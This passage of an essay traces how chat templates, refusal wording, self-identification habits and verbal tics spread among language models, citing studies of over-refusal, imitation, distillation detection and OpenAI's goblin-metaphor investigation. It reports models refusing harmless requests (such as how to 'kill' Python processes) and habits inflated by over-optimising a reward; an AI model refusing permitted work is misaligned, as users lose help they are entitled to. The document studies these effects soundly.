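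Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Suppose A is worth a to a newcomer on its own merits, B is worth b, and each existing user of either adds r to its value. With m users of A and n users of B, the newcomer chooses A if

a + r·m > b + r·n, or equivalently m − n > (b − a)/r

Suppose template B would save a developer ten hours of work compared with template A, and each project already using a template saves the developer another 0.1 hours by providing tools and data. The developer will still choose A once it leads by more than 100 projects. That choice lengthens the lead, giving the next developer more reason to choose A. In Arthur's model, where people with different preferences arrive in random order, all newcomers eventually choose the same technology, and which one they choose depends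 on who happened to arrive early.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. The Navy experiments were badly controlled, and August Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, may have been involved in them. A 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists. In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that people call lock-in. In the first, chance selects one of several equally good options. In the second, it selects one that turns out to be worse, though nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people keep an inferior standard even though they know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost. They regarded only the third as a market failure, and argued that economists had rarely demonstrated a real case of it.

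### Which parts of a chat format are locked in?

The value of r is small for the markers. Hugging Face persuaded developers to publish each model's template alongside its weights, so one piece of software can apply hundreds of different templates. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* supplies corrected templates for use in training 19 model lines, from Cohere to Qwen3.6. Changing the markers is also fairly easy before post-training. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes adapting a Llama base model's tokenizer to ChatML, the format of the training recipe the company wanted to follow.

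The incentives are much stronger for the list of messages, because thousands of applications produce and read it. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, argues that the list may be the wrong design. The model receives both the user's text and its own earlier text as tokens. Providers add hidden material to those tokens, such as tool definitions and reasoning, so the application's list and the provider's record can disagree. Ronacher fears that a formal standard would lock in these faults, and would prefer one designed to keep the two records synchronized.

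This is close to David's story, but it doesn't meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard of proof. Ronacher concedes that the right design is unknown, and nobody can show that developers are refusing a better format that would be worth switching to. Incompatible formats cause problems too, and *Chat Templates* argues for more standardisation because secret and inconsistent templates make it harder to change models.

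What developers have changed so far supports the sceptics in part. ChatML, as OpenAI last documented it, handled only text and had incomplete support for tools and reasoning. Harmony has five roles, in order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. It also divides the model's output into three channels, for private reasoning, calls to tools and the final answer. In the model card's example, the model first reasons that it needs the weather function and then writes a request to it in the commentary channel. (The request calls the function by the wrong name, so the example would probably fail in a real application.)

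OpenAI made these changes without requiring applications to abandon the old list. When a developer sends gpt-oss a "system" message, software relabels it "developer" and reserves the real system message for the model's settings. Applications can therefore keep using the word "system", although it has a different meaning in the prompt the model receives. These additions show that a convention can be extended, but not that it can be replaced, since Harmony still has turns and an assistant.

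Some parts of chat templates have disappeared. By default, Qwen2.5's template included a sentence saying that the model was Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* notes that Qwen3 dropped the sentence and can still name its creator. Templates can also differ within one release. The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) were models of four sizes from one family. With reasoning switched off, only the two larger ones had an empty reasoning section before each answer. The researchers kept this difference because giving the smaller models a prefix absent from their training seemed riskier than the inconsistency.

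### Applying the five tests

Researchers could easily generate random alternatives to the markers, since almost any unused string would do. But a random marker would put a finished model at a disadvantage, because it was trained with different ones, and would probably not harm a new model trained with it. The random marker's score would therefore mostly reflect whether researchers introduced it before or after training.

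The test of small changes is more useful when applied to the order of the parts. Harmony states the reasoning level in its first message. Providers store their calculations for the start of a conversation and charge as little as a tenth of the usual price to reuse them, but only up to the first token that differs. *Chat Templates* points out that a developer who changes the level 120,000 tokens into a conversation must pay up to ten times the stored price to process nearly all of it again. Putting the level just before the latest message would avoid this, though OpenAI would have to train the model to use it there. A developer who never changes the level loses nothing under the present order, so whether that order counts as a defect depends on the cost function.

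History explains the spread of ChatML and the message list quite well, without assuming that they were better than the alternatives. It explains less about why turns and an assistant are nearly universal, since both are useful to anyone selling a service that answers questions. Consistent with this, developers have replaced markers and added roles and channels but kept the assistant. They could have kept it because the role is locked in or because customers want it, and testing this would require a rival product with a different role and comparable training.

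## Refusal phrases and models that claim to be ChatGPT

Early chat assistants shared stock phrases as well as a format. When asked for something harmful, a typical assistant apologised, said it was an AI language model, declined, and ended with moral advice. Developers trained the models to decline, but the apology, the self-description and the advice could have been worded differently or left out. Much of this wording still spread to other companies' models.

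Lambert lists "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!" among the common signs of *over-optimisation* in early chat models. A reward model only approximates what users want, so a chat model trained too heavily against it will overuse whatever the reward model scores highly. Lambert considers it an open question which training errors cause which habits. "As an AI language model" may have begun in example answers that people wrote, or reinforcement learning may have amplified it.

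### Declining with and without the stock phrase

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pushing models' internal activity along 11 different directions associated with refusing. The most common type of refusal, such as a bare refusal or one that cites the model's own limits, depended on the direction.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the stock phrase helps. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. Most of these answers originally had a refusal sentence and an explanation, and Kim and Kim made versions that rearranged or removed the parts. They then gave the models harmful requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as asking how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of each kind of request.

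| Safety answers used in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |

Kim and Kim's explanation is that the refusal sentence is nearly the same in every example, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a word like "shoot" appears. A reason for refusing must fit the request, especially if it names the act, so the model has to take into account what the user is asking for.

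They describe the reasons-only models as comparably safe, which is mostly fair. On one set, though, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four harder safety tests, the two kinds of training gave almost equal averages.

Commercial models made the same mistake in 2023. Claude 2.1, for example, apologised and declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes, which only means stopping running programs. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, because developers' guidelines for the data and the instructions given to the finished model also affect how often it refuses.

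### How ChatGPT's style entered open models

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, other developers began training open models on its answers, sometimes using conversations that users had already posted online instead of querying ChatGPT themselves. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats. They added 27,000 answers from a dataset comparing ChatGPT with human experts and 10,000 examples from public chat servers, then fine-tuned several base models on the combined data.

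Workers who compared the answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More specific measurements showed that the models had learned the style much better than the substance:

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | LLaMA after imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
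| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on factual questions (13 billion weights) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

The style figures for ChatGPT compare two of its answers to the same prompt, so they show roughly how closely a perfect imitation could match ChatGPT's style.

The imitation models also learned to refuse requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues saw this as a benefit because developers didn't have to write their own safety examples. But a developer who collected ChatGPT's outputs for their useful answers would have got the disclaimers too.

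Imitation could improve an ability if the data targeted it. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble the factual test, its score rose from 20 to 27. Later developers also got better results by starting with stronger base models and using a teacher model's judgements as well as its text. In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on dialogues from GPT-3.5, then on GPT-4's ratings of various models' answers. It scored 7.34 on a conversation test, compared with 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. However, GPT-4 also graded that test, which probably favoured a model trained on GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr also remained weak at mathematics and coding.

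### Filtering out the disclaimers

The first version of Zephyr would begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences" even when a user asked how to clean a car. The disclaimer came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 generated. Tunstall and colleagues filtered the set for helpfulness and removed responses with such disclaimers, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

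Other dataset makers took similar steps. According to Hugging Face's *OpenHermes-7B* page, the model's developer trained it on 242,000 entries, mostly written by GPT-4, and filtered out OpenAI refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" examples. The volunteers who wrote the *OpenAssistant Conversations* dataset (2023) worked under rules meant to keep such text out from the start. The rules forbade pasting in unedited text from other sources and specifically mentioned ChatGPT.

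A simple text search can find a fixed phrase, so it is easy to filter out. A tendency to hedge in different words each time is much harder to remove this way. The phrase "As an AI language model" has also affected research prompts, and one in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) still forbids answers that start with it.

Filtering a post-training dataset does not remove refusals from pretraining text, and one result suggests a model may learn to refuse before it has any chat training. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reports that the base version of OLMo 3 refused more than 80% of the time. The cause is uncertain. The model's pretraining data included text from OLMo 2, which could have contained refusals, but a base model may also produce unusable text that a grader counts as a refusal.

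### Models that name the wrong maker

A language model can learn its name only from its training or its prompt. If neither states the name clearly, the model will continue "I am" with whatever name its training text makes most probable. If that text comes from the web, the name may be that of a competitor's well-known model, such as ChatGPT.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, collected several cases:

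| Model | Developer | What it claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | iFlytek | OpenAI had developed it |
| Seed | ByteDance | It was ChatGPT |
| Gemini Pro, asked in Chinese | Google | It was Wenxin, a Baidu model |
| GPT-4, through OpenAI's developer interface | OpenAI | It was GPT-3 |

Spark also gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer site, which led people to suspect it was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said companies train on similar public data, including pages with OpenAI links. The GPT-4 case shows that a model can give the wrong name even if its company didn't copy a competitor.

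Li and colleagues then asked 27 models 77 questions about their identity, and seven gave wrong answers. Spark was not among them. iFlytek had corrected the problem, and the model now introduced itself with the same few sentences each time.

Li and colleagues looked for copying by comparing word patterns in the confused models' answers, such as how often each part of speech appeared. The patterns differed, so they concluded that the models had made up their identities rather than copied another model. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply relabelled. It doesn't rule out that a developer trained on some of ChatGPT's answers, because a model trained that way also learns from the rest of its training data, so its word patterns could still differ from ChatGPT's.

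Models still commonly named the wrong developer in 2026, though OpenAI was no longer the only likely wrong answer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another organisation as their developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) found large differences between successive versions of the same model. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models, using indirect questions designed to expose confusion about identity. The share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspected that the developers had strengthened identity training but did not confirm it. They expected models to do adequately when asked directly about their identity, so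 these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Reasoning may also help models identify themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason before answering, were easily confused about which model they were.

### Deliberate distillation and accidental contamination

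Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that, by its own count, they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic called distillation "widely used and legitimate" and said leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objected to using a competitor's model without permission. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Training on another company's outputs is not unusual in itself; OpenAI, for instance, used text from third-party models for GPT-6 Astra.

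A model's mistaken name is poor evidence in such disputes. A model may pick up a rival's name by accident from web pages, even if its developer has never queried the rival, while a company that deliberately collects a rival's answers can delete the name before training, so its model may identify itself correctly. Models from Moonshot and MiniMax often misidentified themselves in Krishna and Jain's tests, but that does not show whether either company distilled Claude. Identifying which model another was distilled from requires a closer comparison of their text.

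### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI deliberately changed how its models refuse requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI previously trained models either to comply fully or to refuse, typically with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This approach suits plainly malicious requests but not *dual-use* ones, where a general answer would be harmless and a detailed one might be dangerous. In biology, for example, a company had to either refuse many legitimate questions or risk dangerous answers.

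For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to give the most helpful answer its safety policy allows, which it calls a *safe completion*. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s

where s is a safety score from 0 to 1 and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. Some made-up scores for replies to a dangerous request show the effect:

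| Reply | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Earlier training rewarded a model for refusing correctly. The new reward also depends on what the refusal contains, which puts the stock sentence at a disadvantage. In one example, GPT-5 still began with "Sorry" when it declined to give technical details for setting off fireworks, but it also said which details it was withholding and referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals.

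OpenAI compared the two methods by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. The versions differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3, trained with refusals, with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

| Comparison | Rated safe (refusals, safe completions) | Judged more helpful (refusals, safe completions) |
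|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

The first comparison is better evidence for the method than the one between GPT-5 and o3, because those models differ in many other ways. The first comparison shows a large gain in helpfulness, but Yuan and colleagues treat the two versions it compares as equally safe.

Safe-completion training also raised an automatic grader's helpfulness scores on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, a rule the human reviewers did not have.

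Safe completions may also make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Others besides OpenAI also moved away from bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published six months earlier, which describes a preference for answers that are both helpful and within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that give reasons and suggest safer alternatives.

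### Refusal wording in different model families

Refusal wording varies among open models. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) gave 2,000 harmful prompts to models from three families and counted the opening phrases of the safe answers. Llama 3.1's ten most common openings all started with "I can't" and together accounted for 1,119 answers. Mistral's most common opening was "It's important to note that", and Qwen's refusals often began with "I'm sorry".

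*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the old disclaimer "As a language model" is still one of the most frequent openings when Qwen3-8B refuses, along with "I cannot". Llama 3.1 8B mostly uses "I cannot" or "I can't". Qwen's wording could have come from ChatGPT's answers, web pages or examples its developer wrote, and these counts don't show which.

### Was the wording ever frozen?

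Small changes improve the stock refusal. Kim and Kim moved the refusal sentence from the beginning of the training answers to the end. Llama then answered 60% of the harmless requests in one set, up from 39%, with almost no increase in harmful answers. Ranking the stock refusal against thousands of random phrases would add little to this evidence.

The result depends on how developers weigh different errors. If they cared only about preventing harmful answers, the original form would be as good as any Kim and Kim tried, or slightly better. It does badly once they also count the harmless questions a model refuses. Yuan and colleagues think strict refusals were appropriate for GPT-4 in 2023, and that later reasoning models can make finer distinctions. Refusing outright may therefore have suited the models of the time, even if nobody had compared different ways of wording a refusal.

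Copying explains how the disclaimers could reach open models even if no one wanted them there. Zephyr's developers, for example, did not want the disclaimer in their model and removed it once they noticed it.

The wording has also proved fairly easy to change, which is strong evidence that it was not a frozen accident. Dataset makers filtered it out, OpenAI trained its models to decline differently, and iFlytek corrected the related problem of mistaken identity. Changing a finished model can be harder. Lambert advises developers who want to remove excessive refusals to start from a base model, because earlier post-training is difficult to undo. Some measures of refusal also depend on the old phrases. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* treats an answer's first token, "I" for Llama and "I" or "As" for Qwen, as a sign that the model is refusing. Researchers would have to revise that measure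 for a model that begins its refusals with reasons.

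## Telling inheritance from independent invention

Because models copy from one another, a habit's popularity is weak evidence that it is useful. If ten models all end their answers with a summary but eight of them are fine-tuned copies of one original, there are at most three independent cases, and fewer still if the other two developers trained on the original's answers. When two models share a habit, there are three main explanations:

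| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One model learned from the other | Records or tests connect the two, and similar models without the connection lack the habit |
| Both learned from the same sources | The habit is common in human writing, and both base models already show it |
| Both developers found the same good solution | Models with separate histories have the habit, and removing it makes them worse |

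More than one explanation can be true, since developers also copy things that work.

### PhyloLM

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. It treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the model's completion as a variant. It uses characters rather than tokens so that "Biden" counts as the same completion however a model's tokenizer splits it.

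The prompts are fragments of mathematical web pages or computer code, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. A useful prompt leaves models some choice, but not too much. Almost every model would complete "May the force be with" the same way, so its completions could not be used to distinguish them.

The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

where P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's completions of prompt g that start with the characters a, P₂(a|g) is the same share for the second model, and each sum runs over all prompts and completions. S is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the models never give the same completion. The genetic distance between them is −ln S.

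The prompts and completions in this small example come from the paper, but the shares are made up:

| Prompt | Completion | Model A | Model B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "# In observing a Tetrahedron" | "In o" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Previous issue · Next issue ·" | "Volu" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| "Previous issue · Next issue ·" | "Arch" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| "Thank you for visiting nature" | "gift" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
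| "Thank you for visiting nature" | "tour" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.375. Each model's squared shares add up to 2.625, so S = 1.375 / 2.625 = 0.52 and the distance is 0.65. Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts and 32 completions of each, then applied a standard algorithm that turns a table of distances into a tree.

They first tested the method on five models with known ancestry, all descended from Mistral 7B. Two came from OpenChat 3.5, two from OpenHermes 2.5 and one from Zephyr. With mathematical prompts, the tree matched the documented one exactly. With code prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. This is encouraging, but five models can branch in only 15 ways, ignoring the root.

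They then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia, some Falcon models and early GPT-3 models were mixed together, even though four different organisations had built them. Yax and colleagues attribute this to Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages used to train several of these models. Two models can therefore be neighbours in the tree because they were trained on the same pages.

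The tree can mislead in other ways too. Biologists usually compare living species whose common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is still available, so the algorithm puts it at the tip of a branch beside its own descendants. The algorithm also gives every model a single line of descent, but a model that starts with Llama's weights and trains on GPT-4's answers has two parents. Closed chat models are even harder to place, because their providers wrap each prompt in a chat template, which changes the "gene".

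Similarity between models also reflects their ability. Yax and colleagues used it to predict benchmark scores for model families they had left out of the calculation, and the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. Some models may therefore be similar because they are about equally good at continuing a piece of mathematics.

### Family trees from developers' records

Developers who post a model on Hugging Face can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

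Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance by comparing the information that developers provide with fine-tuned models, such as the licence, languages and task. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Random changes would have the opposite effect. If each child independently changed a tenth of its features, it would differ from its parent in a tenth of them and from its sibling in nearly a fifth. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same direction.

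| Trait | Usual direction of change from parent to child | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT | 15% of children have a different licence |
| Task | From general processing, such as filling in missing words, towards classification and reinforcement learning | 23% have a different task |
| Languages | From many languages to a few, usually including English | Not a single figure, because models can list several |
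| Documentation | Shorter and more standardised | About half the parent's length on average |

Some of the licence changes may violate the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers want openness more than they fear legal action.

Sibling models can share a feature that neither inherited from their parent. For example, about 30% of derived models have documentation that mentions automatic generation, probably because popular fine-tuning software writes it. Anyone who looked only at the siblings might conclude that they had inherited this text.

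These findings concern what developers record about their models rather than how the models behave. A model whose developer lists only English may still answer in French. The records also miss some obvious relationships. The 0.5-billion-weight and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5, for instance, count as separate families because neither was fine-tuned from the other.

### Recognising a chatbot from its answers

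Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each chatbot, and it identified the source of 97.1% of new answers. Guessing would give 20%. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

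| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Words shuffled, punctuation and formatting removed | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, words hidden | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Some of the difference between the chatbots is in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Translating the answers into Chinese removes these words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in meaning. But translation preserves the order of the points and the amount of detail, so part of the remaining difference may be in how each chatbot organises an answer.

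Two further experiments tested whether such habits come from a model's original weights or from the text used to fine-tune it. In each, the researchers fine-tuned two models and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Original models | Fine-tuning text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | The same ChatGPT dialogues for both | 59.8% |
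| Qwen2.5 7B, used twice | Llama's answers for one copy, Gemma's for the other | 98.9% |

Llama and Gemma could be told apart with 96.5% accuracy before they learned from the shared dialogues, and with lower accuracy afterward. Different models became hard to distinguish after learning from the same teacher, while identical models became easy to distinguish if their teachers differed. This is strong evidence that style passes through a teacher's text. A family tree based on weights could therefore look quite different from one based on style.

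Sun and colleagues also tried to find each chatbot's closest relative. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chatbots, trained a classifier on all but one of the six, and gave it answers from the one they had left out. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to ChatGPT. Grok's developer could have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, deliberately or through the web, which may explain the result. But the classifier had to choose one of the five models it had been trained on, even if Grok had inherited nothing from any of them.

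The result also does not show the direction of influence. The classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, but any influence probably went from ChatGPT to Phi-4, since Phi-4 is newer and was trained on a lot of synthetic data.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different companies often give similar answers. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models wrote an identical motto, but both were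 versions of Qwen, so their common origin is an obvious explanation.

These results are compatible with the classifier's 97.1% accuracy. Two chatbots might both call time a river, while one opens with "Certainly!" and the other tends to use bullet points. The similarity score mostly reflects the shared idea, and the classifier can use the differences in style.

The similarity scores are also less remarkable than they appear. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even so, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

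Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, the figure was 20% or 32%, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, which also suggests partial convergence. The average would be one if the models were completely distinct and about 22 if they were indistinguishable.

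None of this identifies the cause. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data, similar post-training and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but leave the question open. Shared human sources are a good candidate for the river metaphor, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The metaphor appeared in 90% of the original answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, but nobody has measured how often people would choose it if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

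The river metaphor is also a default that users can partly change. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors on 12 topics, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

### Identifying a student's teacher

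To find out whether one model taught another, researchers compare the student with several candidate teachers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) describes replacing each word in a text with its part of speech, so that "the old dog" becomes "article, adjective, noun". Students kept enough of their teachers' grammatical patterns to identify the teachers with modest accuracy.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had more success by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. They measured each version's *loss* on the candidates' text, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable. Some made-up figures show why the earlier version is needed:

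| Candidate teacher | Student's loss | Earlier version's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The student predicts B's text better than A's, but so did its earlier version, perhaps because B's text is simple. The student has improved more on A's text, so A is the more likely teacher.

This method chose the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained themselves. It also chose the right teacher out of ten for seven public models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But the method failed on the public models when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so those models are harder to test as possible teachers.

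An outside investigator may also have no earlier version to compare. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to grammatical patterns in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Their method, SCOUT, ignores patterns that all the candidates use equally, then checks whether the student is closer to one candidate than the other candidates usually are. They tested it on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two students of R1. SCOUT identified R1 for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. Rawat and colleagues' method did equally well on mathematical prompts when it had the original base model for comparison, but on the two sets of conversational prompts it identified R1 for none of the 12 models on one set and four on the other.

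Ten of these 12 models had received no new text from R1, so its grammatical habits had survived later training for other purposes. All 12 descend from two Qwen models and one teacher, so other habits or teachers may be harder to trace. Still, incidental habits like these are better evidence of descent than correct arithmetic, which any developer would try to produce. The copied spelling mistake in GPT-2's code was informative for the same reason.

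Results are less certain when nobody knows beforehand which model was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved closer to R1 than to any other candidate since its preview version. DeepSeek had released R1 between the two QwQ versions. They call this result preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another and the real teacher may not be on the list. In a test where they removed the real teacher from the list and had set the detection threshold without using any of its students, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

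Even when one model is known to have taught another, some of the habits they share may not have come from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probability of each sentence in a distilled model's reasoning under the teacher and under the student before distillation. Some sentences were already likely under both, and training on the teacher's text only made them more common.

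## OpenAI's goblin metaphors

Outside researchers usually have to trace the origin of a model's habit by comparing finished models, while a developer can also examine the rewards and data it used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare published example of a developer's investigation. It covers a series of models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers on unrelated subjects.

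The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. According to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), GPT-5.5 recommended camera equipment to one user "if you want filthy neon sparkle goblin mode". It told a software founder that it would keep watching a program rather than leave "a little perf [performance] gremlin running unattended".

### Tracing the habit to a reward

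In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the passage is meant to communicate. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming at the time.

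The increase with GPT-5.4, a few months later, was bigger, and this time the investigators found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy added a prompt telling the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

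OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet trend, which it expected to affect all responses more evenly. The argument is weak by itself, because slang from the web would also turn up mainly in playful answers. The concentration shows that the Nerdy prompt brought out the habit, but not how the model acquired it.

The training records are better evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Mentions also rose during training, when the model was learning from its own scored answers rather than from new web pages.

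It is still unclear whether the reward favoured the words or the kind of answer that contained them. Suppose a model explains a software bug twice, once plainly and once with jokes and a goblin metaphor. If the second answer scores higher, training makes both the jokes and the goblin more likely, even if only the jokes raised the score. Investigators could test this by replacing "goblin" with "badger" and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test.

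### From one personality to other answers

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature mentions increased in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

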